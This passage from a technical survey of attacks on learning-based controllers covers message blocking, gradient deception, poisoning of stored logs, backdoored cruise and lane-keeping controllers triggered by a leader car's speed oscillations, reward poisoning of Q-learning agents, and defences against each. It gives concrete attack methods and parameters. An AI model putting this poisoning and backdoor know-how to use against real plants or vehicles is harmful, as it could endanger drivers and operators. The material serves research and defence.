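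Teixeira and colleagues hold both commands and measurements, and prove that each successful sample then shrinks the average error by the usual factor, while each blocked sample leaves it unchanged. If the adversary blocks a fraction ν of the samples, the exponential rate of convergence is proportional to 1 − ν. Blocking 90% of the samples should therefore make convergence ten times slower, and only permanent blocking should stop it. They prove a similar result for random blocking. In simulations of both kinds of blocking, the setting took longer to reach the optimum as the share of blocked messages rose from 20% to 70% and then 90%.

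However, the proof averages successful and blocked samples separately, each over complete probe cycles, whereas a synchronised attack switches between them within every cycle. For example, if commands arrive only while the probe rises from zero to its positive peak, and the adversary blocks the other three quarters of each cycle, the plant holds the probe's peak value while the controller's sine wave falls below zero. Twice the average of p·s is then (π/4 − 1)/π, or about −0.07, so the slope estimate has the wrong sign and the setting slowly moves away from the optimum. Holding removes the bias of order 1/a, but the guarantee for every blocked fraction below one does not extend to every pattern of blocking.

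How the controller treats missing measurements also matters. *Extremum Seeking Control* describes a variant that holds the last command but replaces a missing measurement with zero. If the adversary synchronises the blocking with the probe, the same averaging gives a false slope of 2·c₁·f*/a at the optimum, where f* is the lowest cost. This slope vanishes if f* is zero, as in the simulations of Teixeira and colleagues, but most real costs have a nonzero minimum.

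### Reversing the gradient and copying the probe

An adversary with access to the controller's internal signals can falsify the slope estimate directly. *Extremum Seeking Under Persistent Gradient Deception* (Galarza-Jimenez, Poveda and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an adversary that from time to time sets the estimate to zero, rescales it or reverses its sign. When the cost function is u² and the adversary fully reverses the estimate, the error grows during an attack as fast as it shrinks between attacks, so the controller becomes unstable once the adversary is active at least half of the time.

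For other cost functions, the share of time under attack that the controller is guaranteed to tolerate depends on how unequal the curvatures are. Basic extremum seeking is stable if the attacked share is below 1/(1 + q·ℓ/κ), where ℓ is the steepest curvature, κ is the shallowest, and q is the largest factor by which the adversary can multiply the size of the estimate. In a simulation with two settings and curvatures of 4 and 1, this guarantees stability only below 20%, but the controller still converged at 25% and became unstable at 55%. An accelerated version, which converges faster, has a lower guaranteed tolerance.

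This attack requires more access than blocking messages, but the harm it demonstrates is less specific. Reversing the slope pushes the setting away from the optimum but gives it no other point at which to settle. In the blocking attack, the zero command gives the controller a second cost to compare, and the controller settles where the two costs are equal.

*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversary with much finer control, again without false data. In its example, two companies each use extremum seeking to set a price. Each company adds its own sinusoidal probe to its price and multiplies its profit by the same sinusoid. Without interference, the prices approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither company can gain by changing only its own price.

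The deceiving company learns the other's probe and adds a copy of it, scaled by a factor δ, to its own price. The victim's profit now varies with the probe for two reasons. Its own price is changing, and so is its rival's. The victim's algorithm attributes the whole variation to its own price, so its slope estimate becomes

(effect of its own price) + δ·(effect of the rival's price)

When a rival raises its price, the victim gains customers. The victim's algorithm attributes the extra sales to its own price rises, so it sets its price too high.

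The deceiver picks a profit target and increases δ while its own profit is below the target, which does not require knowing the victim's profit function. With a unit cost of 30 for both companies, the equilibrium prices are about 43.3 for the victim and 36.7 for the deceiver, who earns about 222. For a target of 1,000, δ settles at 0.79. The victim's price rises to about 58.3 and the deceiver's to 44.1, while the victim's profit falls from about 889 to 829. For targets between 222 and 889, both companies earn more than at the original equilibrium, so a victim that monitors its profit may see an improvement.

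In this model the deceiver can reach any positive profit by adjusting δ, and so move the victim's price along a continuous range. Very high profit targets are fragile, because the system converges from a narrower range of starting prices as the target rises. Some other games are immune. The deception has no effect on a victim if the victim's own action and the rival's action each stop affecting the victim's cost at exactly the same combinations of actions. No choice of parameters gives the two-company market this property.

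Tang and colleagues compare the probe to a secret key, because the same signal encodes the exploration and decodes the result. The deceiver must know the probe's phase as well as its frequency. A phase error multiplies the deception's effect by the cosine of the error, so a quarter-cycle error removes the effect. Synchronised blocking also fails if the blocked half-cycle starts a quarter of a cycle late, because c₁ is then zero. *Extremum Seeking Control* notes that zero-mean random noise can replace the sine wave as the probe. An adversary who cannot observe that noise as it is sent would find it much harder to synchronise an attack with it.

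## A self-tuning regulator whose stored data are altered

An adversary who blocks messages to an extremum-seeking controller can push it to one of two wrong settings. Adversaries have finer control over a self-tuning regulator if they can edit the records it uses to estimate its model. In the simplest case, the adversary picks a single number that determines how the whole loop behaves.

### Shifting a single estimate

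Take a plant with one state variable,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where x is the deviation from the desired value, u is the control input and w is random noise with a variance of 1. The regulator knows how strongly the input acts but has to estimate a. It applies u = −â·x, where â is the estimate. If the estimate is correct, the input cancels the old deviation and only noise remains. Least squares gives

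â = Σ x(s)·[x(s+1) − u(s)] / Σ x(s)²

with both sums running over all the records. Suppose that a = 0.9 and the deviation is 2. A correct regulator applies −1.8, the next state is 0 without noise, and the record implies that a = 1.8/2 = 0.9.

Now let the adversary raise the next state in every record by c·x(t), while the live measurements stay accurate. With c = 0.5, the record above shows a next state of 1 and implies that a = 2.8/2 = 1.4. Every other record shifts the same way, so the estimate tends to a + c. The regulator then applies u = −(a + c)·x, and the real plant follows

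x(t+1) = −c·x(t) + w(t)

The parameter a has dropped out, so an adversary can choose the behaviour of the loop without knowing the plant. Imposing a particular gain k does require knowing a, because the adversary must set c = k − a. For a = 0.9 the results are:

| c | Estimate of a | Each deviation is multiplied by | Long-run variance of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
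| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1.9 | −1 | Grows steadily without limit |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | −1.1 | Grows exponentially |

At c = −0.9 the regulator applies no control at all. At c = 0.5 the loop is stable and only a little noisier than it should be, but the excess loss keeps accumulating. If the loss at each step is x², the excess is a third of a unit per step, or about 3,300 units over 10,000 steps. With unaltered data, the regret (the total excess loss) in this example grows roughly as the logarithm of time and would be about 9. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2022) proves that logarithmic growth is the best possible when only a is unknown, and that the best possible growth is the square root of time when the effect of the input is unknown too.

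The stored data may not reveal the change. Statistical tests usually look at the residuals, the differences between the recorded next states and the fitted model's predictions. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2023) shows that alterations unrelated to the noise tend to enlarge the residuals and can also make successive residuals correlated. The shift by c·x does neither, because the altered next state is (a + c)·x + u + w and the fitted model predicts (a + c)·x + u, so the residual is the original noise w. Russo also computed attacks on a plant with four state variables while limiting the relative change in several such test statistics. With a limit of 5%, the average error in the estimated A matrix was still about 2.

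A simpler check would catch the scalar attack if the database stores each state twice, once as the outcome of one step and once as the start of the next, because the two copies would disagree. If it stores each state once, the adversary has to make the false states fit together. Let η(t) be the amount added to x(t). The rule

η(t+1) = (a + c)·η(t) + c·x(t)

produces the same false estimate, but the alterations stay bounded only if a + c lies between −1 and 1. An adversary could hold the estimate at 0.4 this way but not at 1.4, and would have to know a.

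An adversary who can alter the plant's input can get the same result without falsifying any data, much as the disturbance in Tsakalis's example imitated a different plant. If the adversary physically adds c·x(t) to the input while the regulator learns, the estimate again tends to a + c, and the loop factor becomes −c once the adversary stops. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) covers the case with several states and inputs. With added feedback L·x, the learner's data come from a system with A + B·L in place of A, so the result does not depend on the learning algorithm. The paper mainly studies the reverse situation, in which a defender misleads an attacker who is learning how to disturb an aircraft. In its simulation, two published learning algorithms both converged to the gain the defender had predicted.

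Their deceiver has to know the plant, because the learner weighs the deviation against the cost of control rather than simply cancelling it. This also limits which targets the deceiver can choose. For a plant with one state, the learned gain always has the correct sign, so the deceiver can make it too weak or too strong but cannot reverse it.

### Optimistic control and its confidence set

Chekan and Langbort studied altered records in a more elaborate regulator, which Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) proposed in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*. The plant has several states and inputs and follows x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise, with both matrices unknown. Each step costs a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. For any given A and B, a standard formula called the Riccati equation gives the best feedback gain and the lowest average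 cost, J. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It fits A and B to the records by least squares, with a small penalty on large parameters.
2. It surrounds the fit with a confidence set, a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen high probability.
3. It picks the model in that region with the lowest J and uses the best gain for that model.
4. It keeps this gain until the data have become much more informative, because frequent changes of gain add cost.

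Control theorists call this optimism in the face of uncertainty, and it replaces the test signals that other designs need. If the true parameters lie in the set, the chosen model predicts a cost no higher than the true optimum. Either the plant performs as well as predicted and there is no regret, or it performs worse and the new data provide evidence against the model. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved that regret grows as the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors.

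The confidence set contains every parameter matrix Θ for which

trace[(Θ̂ − Θ)ᵀ·V·(Θ̂ − Θ)] ≤ β

Here Θ̂ is the least-squares fit, and V is the sum of the squares and products of the recorded states and inputs. V grows roughly in proportion to time, while β grows only logarithmically, so the set keeps shrinking. The formula for β accounts for random noise but not for altered records.

### The database attack

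In Chekan and Langbort's model, live readings are unaltered, but the adversary can replace a stored state starting one step after the controller records it. The adversary may know the plant completely, but no alteration can exceed a size Λ, which the controller is given. The attack requires live and stored data to be separate, as they are in cloud-based controllers and in robots that upload their data to a shared repository. Chekan and Langbort also cite an attack on a container ship in which someone changed stored data to redirect its shipments.

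In the scalar example, suppose c = 0.5, the designer allows any a between −2 and 2, and the confidence set should contain the true value with 99% probability. The formula for β then gives a set that extends 0.17 either side of the estimate after 1,000 steps and 0.055 after 10,000. The true value is 0.5 from the estimate, so it lies outside the set in both cases. More data narrow the set around the wrong value, and optimism can't correct the error because the algorithm chooses only from models in the set.

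The set can also move entirely outside the permitted range. If the designer had allowed only values up to 1, a narrow set around 1.4 would leave the algorithm no model to choose. Chekan and Langbort note that the algorithm then fails completely, though an operator could treat the failure as an alarm.

In 10 simulated runs of the unmodified algorithm under attack, each 10,000 steps long on a plant with two states and two inputs, the confidence set failed to contain the true parameters on an average of 8,377 steps per run. The estimate of one entry of A settled at a wrong value, and regret grew linearly with time instead of with its square root. The plant is stable without control, so the simulation measures excess control cost and gives little evidence about instability.

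The simulated adversary was not even trying to steer. Chekan and Langbort used random alterations that average zero, and such alterations still bias least squares, because each altered state serves as the starting point of one step as well as the outcome of another. In the scalar example, independent random errors in the stored states multiply the estimate by

variance of x / (variance of x + variance of the errors)

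Errors as large as the deviations themselves would therefore pull the estimate from 0.9 to 0.45, however many records the regulator collects.

### Widening the confidence set

Chekan and Langbort's repair keeps the algorithm and enlarges β. The square root of β gains an extra term of

Λ·(ϑ + 1)·√((n + m)·N) / √λ

where N is the number of altered records, ϑ is a known limit on the size of the true parameters, n and m are the numbers of states and inputs, and λ is the weight of the penalty in the least-squares fit. They prove that the enlarged set contains the true parameters with the chosen probability.

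The usefulness of the larger set depends on N. In the scalar example with c = 0.5, few alterations in 10,000 steps would exceed 2.5, so we take Λ = 2.5. If the adversary alters 100 records and then stops, the set extends about 0.8 on either side of the estimate after 10,000 steps and 0.08 after a million. If the adversary alters every record, the extra term grows as fast as the square root of V and the set stops shrinking. It then extends about 6.5 on either side, which covers the whole permitted range from −2 to 2, so it contains the true value but does not narrow that range.

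Optimism then makes matters worse, because if control effort is penalised, the plant in the permitted range with the lowest penalty is the one with a = 0. That plant needs no control, so the algorithm would apply none. An adversary who wanted to switch the regulator off could therefore use the defence itself to do it.

In their introduction, Chekan and Langbort promise a guaranteed sub-linear regret under attack. Their theorem proves that over T steps the regret is at most of order

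(Λ·√N)^p · √T, with p < 2 + 2(n + m + 1)

The large exponent comes mostly from the proof's bound on the size of the states, which is itself a high power of Λ·√N. For two states and two inputs, p can be anything below 12.

If N stays fixed while T grows, regret grows as the square root of time, so the promise holds. If the adversary alters records throughout, N equals T and the bound becomes T^((p+1)/2). (The paper prints the exponent as p + 1/2, which would make the bound even weaker.) The proof does not bring p below 1, so it guarantees neither sub-linear nor linear regret under continual alteration. Between these extremes, the bound is sub-linear only if N grows more slowly than T^(1/p). With p close to 12, a run a million times longer could contain only about three times as many alterations.

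The controller also needs a limit on N to compute the narrower set. Without one, it has to treat every record as false and use the set that stops shrinking.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives a much milder result for a simpler problem, linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, with no state carried over to the next step. Alterations of total size C add only about d·C to the regret, where d is the dimension of the actions, so altering every reward adds regret in proportion to time. In a control loop, one bad input also enlarges later states, which may explain part of the difference, but the control bound is probably loose as well. Chekan and Langbort give no example in which regret grows nearly as fast as their bound allows.

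In their simulation, the repaired algorithm performed better than the theorem guarantees. The estimates approached the true parameters, and regret grew sub-linearly despite the attack. However, they tested only the random alterations described above. The same result may not hold against an adversary who chooses alterations to steer the estimate, because a set can contain the true parameters even when the optimistic choice from it is far from them.

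### Whether feedback amplifies or corrects the error

Chekan and Langbort began with two opposing intuitions, one that feedback would amplify the damage from false data and the other that fresh measurements would correct it. The scalar example shows when each is right.

Amplification occurs when the alterations can grow with the plant's state, as the shift c·x does. With c = 1.1, larger deviations lead to larger alterations, so the estimate stays wrong by 1.1 and nothing inside the loop stops the deviations from growing.

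If the adversary can instead change only the recorded next states, each by at most Λ, the estimate cannot shift by more than Λ divided by the root-mean-square of the recorded deviations. The loop becomes unstable only if the shift reaches 1, so the adversary can no longer sustain the growth once that root-mean-square exceeds Λ. Ordinary least squares provides this protection without any widened set, but it limits the swings only to a scale set by Λ, which may still be far too large for the plant.

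New, unaltered data also correct the estimate, though not completely. Suppose the database holds 1,000 records with an average squared deviation of 1, and the adversary edits them all with c = 1.2 and then loses access. If the plant starts from a deviation of 1 and there is no new noise, it swings back and forth with growing amplitude and reaches about 6.9 after 14 steps. Least squares gives large swings a lot of weight, so by then the new records have pulled the shift below 1, and the swings die out. The shift stops at about 0.81 because a plant at rest supplies no new information, which leaves the regulator stable but badly tuned. Ordinary noise would slowly continue the correction.

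The database attack is designed to prevent this recovery. The adversary can edit each record one step after the controller stores it, so unaltered records do not accumulate.

### A known bound, honest live data and a linear plant

Chekan and Langbort justify the bound Λ by arguing that a very large alteration would look inconsistent with the live state. This is reasonable for a plant near rest, but it does not give the designer a value for Λ. If Λ is too small, the set may again exclude the truth, and if it is too large, the controller learns slowly or not at all. Pooling data would make a controller less dependent on any one database. In *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*, Fallah (2025) finds that when similar plants learn together, each still benefits even if a small fraction of the group is adversarial.

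The proof also needs a restriction that the attack model does not impose. It uses a standard inequality that holds only if each stored starting state is independent of the noise in the next step. An adversary who edits a state after seeing the next one can make the alteration depend on that noise, so the theorem does not strictly cover every adversary that the model allows.

Unaltered live measurements contain information that the repaired algorithm does not use. In the scalar example, successive deviations are uncorrelated when the loop is correctly tuned, but have a correlation of −c under attack. With 100 live measurements, the sampling error in this correlation is about 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 would be detectable even though the stored residuals look perfect. A controller could also avoid the database, because least squares needs only running totals, which are 18 numbers for two states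 and two inputs. If the controller keeps these totals in its own protected memory and updates them from live data, altering the old records has no effect. The attack therefore matters most when a remote estimator relies on the stored history, or when engineers later use that history to redesign the controller.

If the adversary can also falsify live readings, the guarantee for the widened set no longer holds. Even accurate data do not ensure low regret if the adversary can disturb the plant. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) gives an example with one state, an unknown a and correct measurements, for a controller designed to keep the largest possible deviation small. The adversary moves the state away from zero with a single disturbance. The controller applies no input because every value of a that it started with still fits the data, and the state stays where it is because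 the true a is 1. In a run of 2,000 steps, the regret was 333 and still growing linearly.

The plant is assumed to be linear because the confidence set is meant to contain the true A and B, and a nonlinear plant has no such matrices. A modelling error affects the recorded next state in the same way as an alteration, so a large enough Λ could cover both. But a modelling error is present at every step, so a controller that allowed for it would have to use the set that stops shrinking even if its data were unaltered.

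## Controllers retrained from recorded operation

Many controllers are retuned periodically rather than at every step. Engineers log the plant's operation for a period, compute new settings from the whole log, install them and leave them fixed until the next retuning. In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) gave what they believed to be the first analysis of poisoning attacks on controllers tuned this way.

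In the database attack of the previous section, the adversary edits records while the regulator keeps learning from them. An adversary who alters a finished log can instead read all of it first and plan every alteration together. The resulting controller replaces the old one all at once, and no new measurement corrects it until the next retuning. But the adversary gets only one attempt per retuning, and the engineers can test the new controller before they install it.

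Russo and Proutiere describe the attack as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the designer finds the controller that performs best on the altered log. In the outer problem, the adversary looks for the alterations that make this controller perform worst on the real plant, within limits on their size and on the share of entries altered. The outer problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so researchers accept a good local solution. Smaller alterations than those reported might therefore do the same harm.

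The alterations can be very small. Sasahara (2025) simulated six plants in *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, including a set of three connected tanks that is stable without any control. Changing the tank log by at most 0.5% of each signal's largest value produced a controller that made the tanks unstable, with deviations doubling about every 43 seconds. Across the six plants, random errors had to be roughly ten to a hundred times larger to cause instability as often.

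These logs were short, with only twice as many samples as the plant had states and inputs combined. The adversary also knew the plant, the design method and the exact log. When the adversary had to plan the attack using a different log from the same plant, the alterations had to be ten to a hundred times larger. Keeping logs confidential is therefore a partial defence.

### A cruise controller with a hidden resonance

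A controller that makes the plant unstable would probably fail its first test. *BADControl*, a paper by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, studies car controllers that pass ordinary tests and fail only when someone later supplies a signal with a particular rhythm. Security researchers call this kind of hidden weakness a backdoor and the signal that activates it a trigger.

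The weakness is in how the controller responds to oscillations. A steady oscillation that disturbs a linear control loop eventually makes the loop oscillate at the same frequency. The amplification at that frequency is the size of the loop's oscillation divided by the size of the disturbance. The adversary alters the log so that the controller fitted to it has the highest possible peak amplification. The changes must be small, be limited to part of the log and leave the loop stable. The car then behaves almost normally at most frequencies.

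In a calculation for lane keeping, altering 10% of the log's entries by up to 0.1% of its largest value raised the peak amplification from 1 to 2.5. Altering every entry raised it to 5. The calculation requires a model of the vehicle, and the adversary needs access to the log, for example through a data supplier or compromised recorders in a test fleet.

This gives the adversary less control than imposing a target policy would. The adversary raises one property of the controller as far as possible, but the car's dynamics and the design method largely determine the frequency of the peak.

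Burbano and colleagues attacked two common types of controller, PID and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in lane keeping and in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A PID controller responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. An LQR applies the feedback gain that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs.

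The cruise-control tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker drove in front of an ordinary car, which the victim followed, and repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The ordinary car passed these speed changes on to the victim, which amplified them. When the attacker's maximum acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 metres per second squared, the victim hit the ordinary car in every run, with either a PID or an LQR controller. At 3 or below, they collided in 33% of runs with PID and 78% with LQR. Cars with clean controllers never crashed.

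In the lane-keeping tests, also simulated, patches on the road made the victim's estimate of the lane centre oscillate. The headline figure of 62%, for the PID controller, is the share of the car's width that crossed the lane marking, not the attack's success rate. For a car 2.09 metres wide, that is about 1.3 metres. With LQR the figure was 43%, or 0.9 metres. The figure for clean controllers was 0% because Burbano and colleagues set the disturbance just strong enough for a clean car to touch the marking.

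The physical tests used small robots in a simplified version of the cruise-control scenario, with one robot following another in a straight line at about 1 metre per second. The backdoored robot collided in half of the trials when the leader varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, and in all of them when the leader varied its speed by 0.5 or 0.75. The clean robot never collided. The physical tests did not cover lane keeping, and none of the victims had an anomaly detector or an evasive manoeuvre that might have prevented a collision.

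The trigger doesn't have to be exact. Random errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared in the attacker's acceleration did not change the number of crashes, and errors of up to 1 metre per second squared reduced it to about 60% of that.

Burbano and colleagues also ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous driving manoeuvres, 30 times against each backdoored cruise controller. It found one crash with PID and none with LQR. Acero is badly suited to finding this weakness because at each step it picks the action that brings a collision closest, whereas the attack first has to let the gap widen. Other tests may do better. Measuring the car's response at a range of frequencies, a standard procedure in control engineering, should reveal a large peak.

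### Two ways to limit the peak

The first defence that Burbano and colleagues tried was regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the design problem. They varied the weight of the penalty and reported the lowest peak they found, here converted from decibels:

| Poisoned controller | Peak amplification without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
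| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

For PID the penalty acts directly on the controller's gains, so a heavy enough penalty removes any peak by switching the controller off. The table doesn't show how much the best weight reduces ordinary performance. For LQR the penalty acts on intermediate quantities, and a very heavy one only produces the controller an engineer would get by fitting a model with least squares. That controller can still have a sharp peak, as the cruise-control result shows.

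Sasahara had found regularisation much more successful for LQR. On all six plants it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 30% or less with almost no loss of performance. But Sasahara counted an attack as successful only if the loop became unstable, and a stable loop can still have a dangerous peak.

The second defence, robust optimisation, limits the peak directly. The designer assumes that no entry in the log is wrong by more than ε and accepts only controllers whose peak would stay below a chosen limit for every log within that distance of the recorded one. This gives infinitely many conditions, which the matrix S-lemma reduces to one that a computer can check. The guarantee holds as long as the adversary changes no entry by more than ε. In simulated cruise control with LQR, the protected controller's frequency response stayed close to the clean controller's, and Burbano and colleagues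 report that the attacker could no longer cause crashes.

The drawbacks of this protection depend on ε. Sasahara tested a similar design that guarantees only stability. Allowing for errors of 0.001% of the largest logged value left the control cost almost unchanged on three plants but more than tripled it on a fourth. At 0.1%, the size of the alteration that produced the lane-keeping peak of 2.5, no controller met the conditions on five of the six plants. Longer logs might help, but a designer who sets ε high enough to cover realistic tampering may find no controller that meets the conditions.

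### Logs that mislead every design method

Both attacks above rely on knowing how the designer computes the controller. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* proves that an adversary with access to the log can attack without this knowledge or a model of the plant. The attack makes the plant's dynamics appear shifted so far that no linear feedback can stabilise both the apparent plant and the real one.

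The heated tank, for example, has a = 0.9 and is stable with gains between −0.2 and 3.8. A designer who estimates a = 2.9 from the altered log needs a gain between 3.8 and 7.8 to stabilise the apparent tank, and every gain in that range makes the real tank unstable. With a shift of 1.9 instead of 2, gains between 3.6 and 3.8 would stabilise both tanks, and a designer might happen to choose one. A shift of 2 is therefore the smallest that works against every design method. A shift of just over 1 was enough in the previous section because the adversary knew that the regulator would try to cancel each deviation completely.

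In a simulation of a chemical reactor with four state variables and 15 logged steps, the design software reported a stable loop, but the actual loop diverged. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise, though more noise required a larger shift.

A shift this large is hard to hide from anyone who knows the process. To look like one continuous run, the altered log must behave as the apparent plant would. In a tank with a = 2.9 and no change in heating, a deviation of 0.1 degrees would grow to more than 4,000 degrees in ten minutes. A shift of −2 keeps the numbers smaller, but the recorded temperature would jump from one side of its target to the other every minute, which a tank of water does not do by itself. The attack is most dangerous where engineers use direct design methods because they know little about how the plant should behave.

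### Starting again from protected data

Without such outside knowledge, no test can settle whether a log is genuine. Shinohara and colleagues prove this for a plant whose inputs and some of whose sensor records are in protected storage, while the adversary can alter the other sensor records at will. Suppose that at some moment the record shows 2 for a protected sensor and 3 for an unprotected one. The unprotected sensor may really have measured 3. Or it may respond to the plant differently and have measured 5, with the adversary subtracting the protected sensor's reading from its record throughout the log. Both histories leave identical data, so any test must give the same result for both. Knowing how many sensors the adversary has altered does not help.

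They also conclude that the unprotected records don't help a designer who wants a guarantee against the worst case, because for any plant that fits the protected records, some alteration would explain the unprotected ones. They further conclude that no design based on the log alone can guarantee that an unprotected output will stay within a safety limit, so engineers should protect the records of every output that has such a limit. These results assume that alterations can be of any size. If a designer can justify a bound on their size, such as ε, the unprotected records are useful again.

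Their remedy, Secure DeePC, builds on data-enabled predictive control, which has no explicit model. That method combines stretches of the old log into a trajectory that continues the latest measurements, chooses the combination with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first part and repeats the calculation. The secure version starts with only the protected records and adds a tiny random signal to the input for excitation. It then learns from the live data how each unprotected output depends on recent inputs and protected outputs, and applies this relation to the old protected records to rebuild the unprotected ones. Comparing the rebuilt records with the stored ones also reveals what the adversary changed.

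Shinohara and colleagues simulated a pendulum balanced on a cart and altered the record of the cart's speed. The ordinary method became unstable in all 20 trials. A controller that used only protected records followed its target but repeatedly broke the speed limit, which it could not take into account. Secure DeePC broke the limit briefly at the start and then respected it. With these settings, rebuilding the old log was quicker than collecting a new one because it needed at least 39 consecutive inputs instead of 67.

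The proof assumes that the plant is linear, there is no noise, live measurements are accurate, and the protected sensors together determine the plant's full state. With noise, the controller can't rebuild the records exactly, and Shinohara and colleagues leave that case to later work.

### Retraining again and again

A plant that engineers retune every month gives the adversary many attempts and the learner many chances to recover. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse a learner that receives its data in batches and keeps only its current parameters and a few summaries. After each batch it minimises the error on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters. With a single parameter w, the update is a weighted average,

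w(t) = (1 − c)·z(t) + c·w(t−1)

where z(t) is the value that fits the new batch best, and c, between 0 and 1, grows with the penalty.

One way to classify attacks is by how their frequency and size change as the number of batches, T, grows, and by whether their alterations average zero. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number. The adversary's budget is the expected squared size of the alterations to one batch. An attack is unbounded if this budget grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly. An attack is shifted if the alterations have a nonzero average, and unshifted if they average zero.

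Each update is a zero-sum game. The adversary chooses alterations to make the learner's error on all the batches so far as large as possible, and the learner chooses the penalty to make it as small as possible. The learner doesn't know which batches are poisoned. The results are:

| Attack | Can the learner still converge to the truth? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted, bounded or unbounded | No guarantee is possible |
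| Frequent, unbounded and unshifted | No guarantee is possible |
| Infrequent, even if unbounded | Yes, if it checks batches against each other |
| Frequent, bounded and unshifted | Yes, and a suitable penalty speeds it up |

A single parameter is enough to prove the negative results. Suppose the learner retrains the tank's gain, unaltered batches give 1.8, and the adversary alters every batch to give 0.6. With c = 0.5, the gain falls from 1.8 to 1.2, then 0.9, then 0.75, and approaches 0.6. A heavier penalty slows the change, but the gain still approaches 0.6 unless the penalty is so heavy that the learner stops learning, in which case it also keeps its initial error. Hu and Duan present this as a failure to converge, but it is also steering, because the adversary sets the endpoint by choosing the shift.

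Alterations to the recorded data tend to cancel out if they average to zero. The average of T independent errors, each with variance M, has variance M/T, which goes to zero as T grows unless M grows as fast as T.

For infrequent attacks, an obvious defence is to reject any batch that causes a large update. But a large update may also come from an honest batch that corrects an earlier poisoned one. Task-to-task verification avoids this confusion by combining the last two updates so that the influence of older batches cancels. In the one-parameter case with c = 0.5, the score is the size of

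2·(latest update) − (update before it)

which equals z(t) − z(t−1), the difference between the two batches. If the gain falls from 1.8 to 1.2 after a poisoned batch and rises to 1.5 after an honest one, the score is 2 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2, exactly the gap between 0.6 and 1.8. When the score is too high, the learner can't tell which of the two batches is false, so it discards both and returns to its earlier parameters.

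Hu and Duan prove that when K of T batches are poisoned, the expected squared error is at most a constant times K²/T. Doubling the number of poisoned batches therefore requires up to four times as many batches in total for the same guarantee. The score can't expose an adversary who alters every batch in the same way, because the batches then agree. In the tank example, the fall from 1.8 to 1.2 and then 0.9 gives a score of zero.

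If attacks are frequent but bounded and unshifted, discarding suspicious batches would leave almost nothing to learn from. The learner still converges under these attacks, but the adversary can slow it by concentrating noise on the parameters that the data determine least well. Hu and Duan's second defence adjusts the penalty separately for each direction of parameter change, so that one weak direction does not dominate the error. They prove the improvement in a special case where the set of vulnerable directions stays the same.

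The main experiments used image classification, with 100 batches. When ten batches were poisoned with shifted alterations, the verification score flagged all ten, and accuracy on one of the two data sets stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. A method that stores old examples and retrains on them resisted these attacks better than an undefended learner that stored none, because the stored examples were clean, but it did worse when attacks were frequent.

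The positive results do not directly apply to a physical controller. The proofs cover linear regression in which every batch shares the same true parameters and the adversary changes only the outcomes, not the conditions under which the learner observed them. In a controller's log, however, the controller installed last month shaped this month's data. Real plants also age, and Hu and Duan point out that a malicious shift can be statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate one. They also assume that enough batches carry information about every parameter, but a well-regulated plant may not produce such batches without test signals.

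The negative results carry over more easily, because a method that handles changing plants and feedback must also handle the simple one-parameter case, where no choice of penalty gives a guarantee against frequent shifted attacks. A controller can overcome this limit only by using information from outside the poisoned batches, such as the protected records in Secure DeePC.

Long-run convergence is also a weak guarantee for a physical plant, because the plant's stability at any time depends on the controller installed then. If one poisoned batch gives the tank a gain of 4.5, later batches may bring the gain back to 1.8, but the tank is unstable from the day of installation until the next retuning, unless a test catches the bad gain or a fallback controller takes over.

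## A Q-learning agent whose rewards are altered

Unlike a self-tuning regulator, which learns only from records of how the plant responds, a Q-learning agent also learns from rewards. An adversary who can change those rewards can steer the agent without altering a sensor reading or a command. Researchers who study this attack mostly consider chatbots and recommender systems, where users supply the rewards. A plant controller usually calculates its reward from measurements such as energy use or product quality, so an adversary might only need access to a meter that the controller uses solely for that calculation.

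Zhang and colleagues asked how large the changes to the rewards must be to impose a target policy, and how long the attack takes.

### The altered update

With an altered reward, the Q-learning update after action a in state s becomes

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·(r + δ + γ·M)

Here r is the true reward, M is the highest entry for the new state, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. The adversary's alteration is δ, which can be anywhere from −Δ to Δ at each step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps trying every action.

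A target policy may specify actions for only some states, called the target states. The attack cost here is the expected number of steps on which, in at least one target state, the highest-valued action in the Q-table is not one the target policy specifies. An attack is feasible if this number stays finite however long the agent runs, which means the agent eventually adopts the target policy for good. The adversary has white-box access to the agent and knows the environment.

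### How far the Q-values can move

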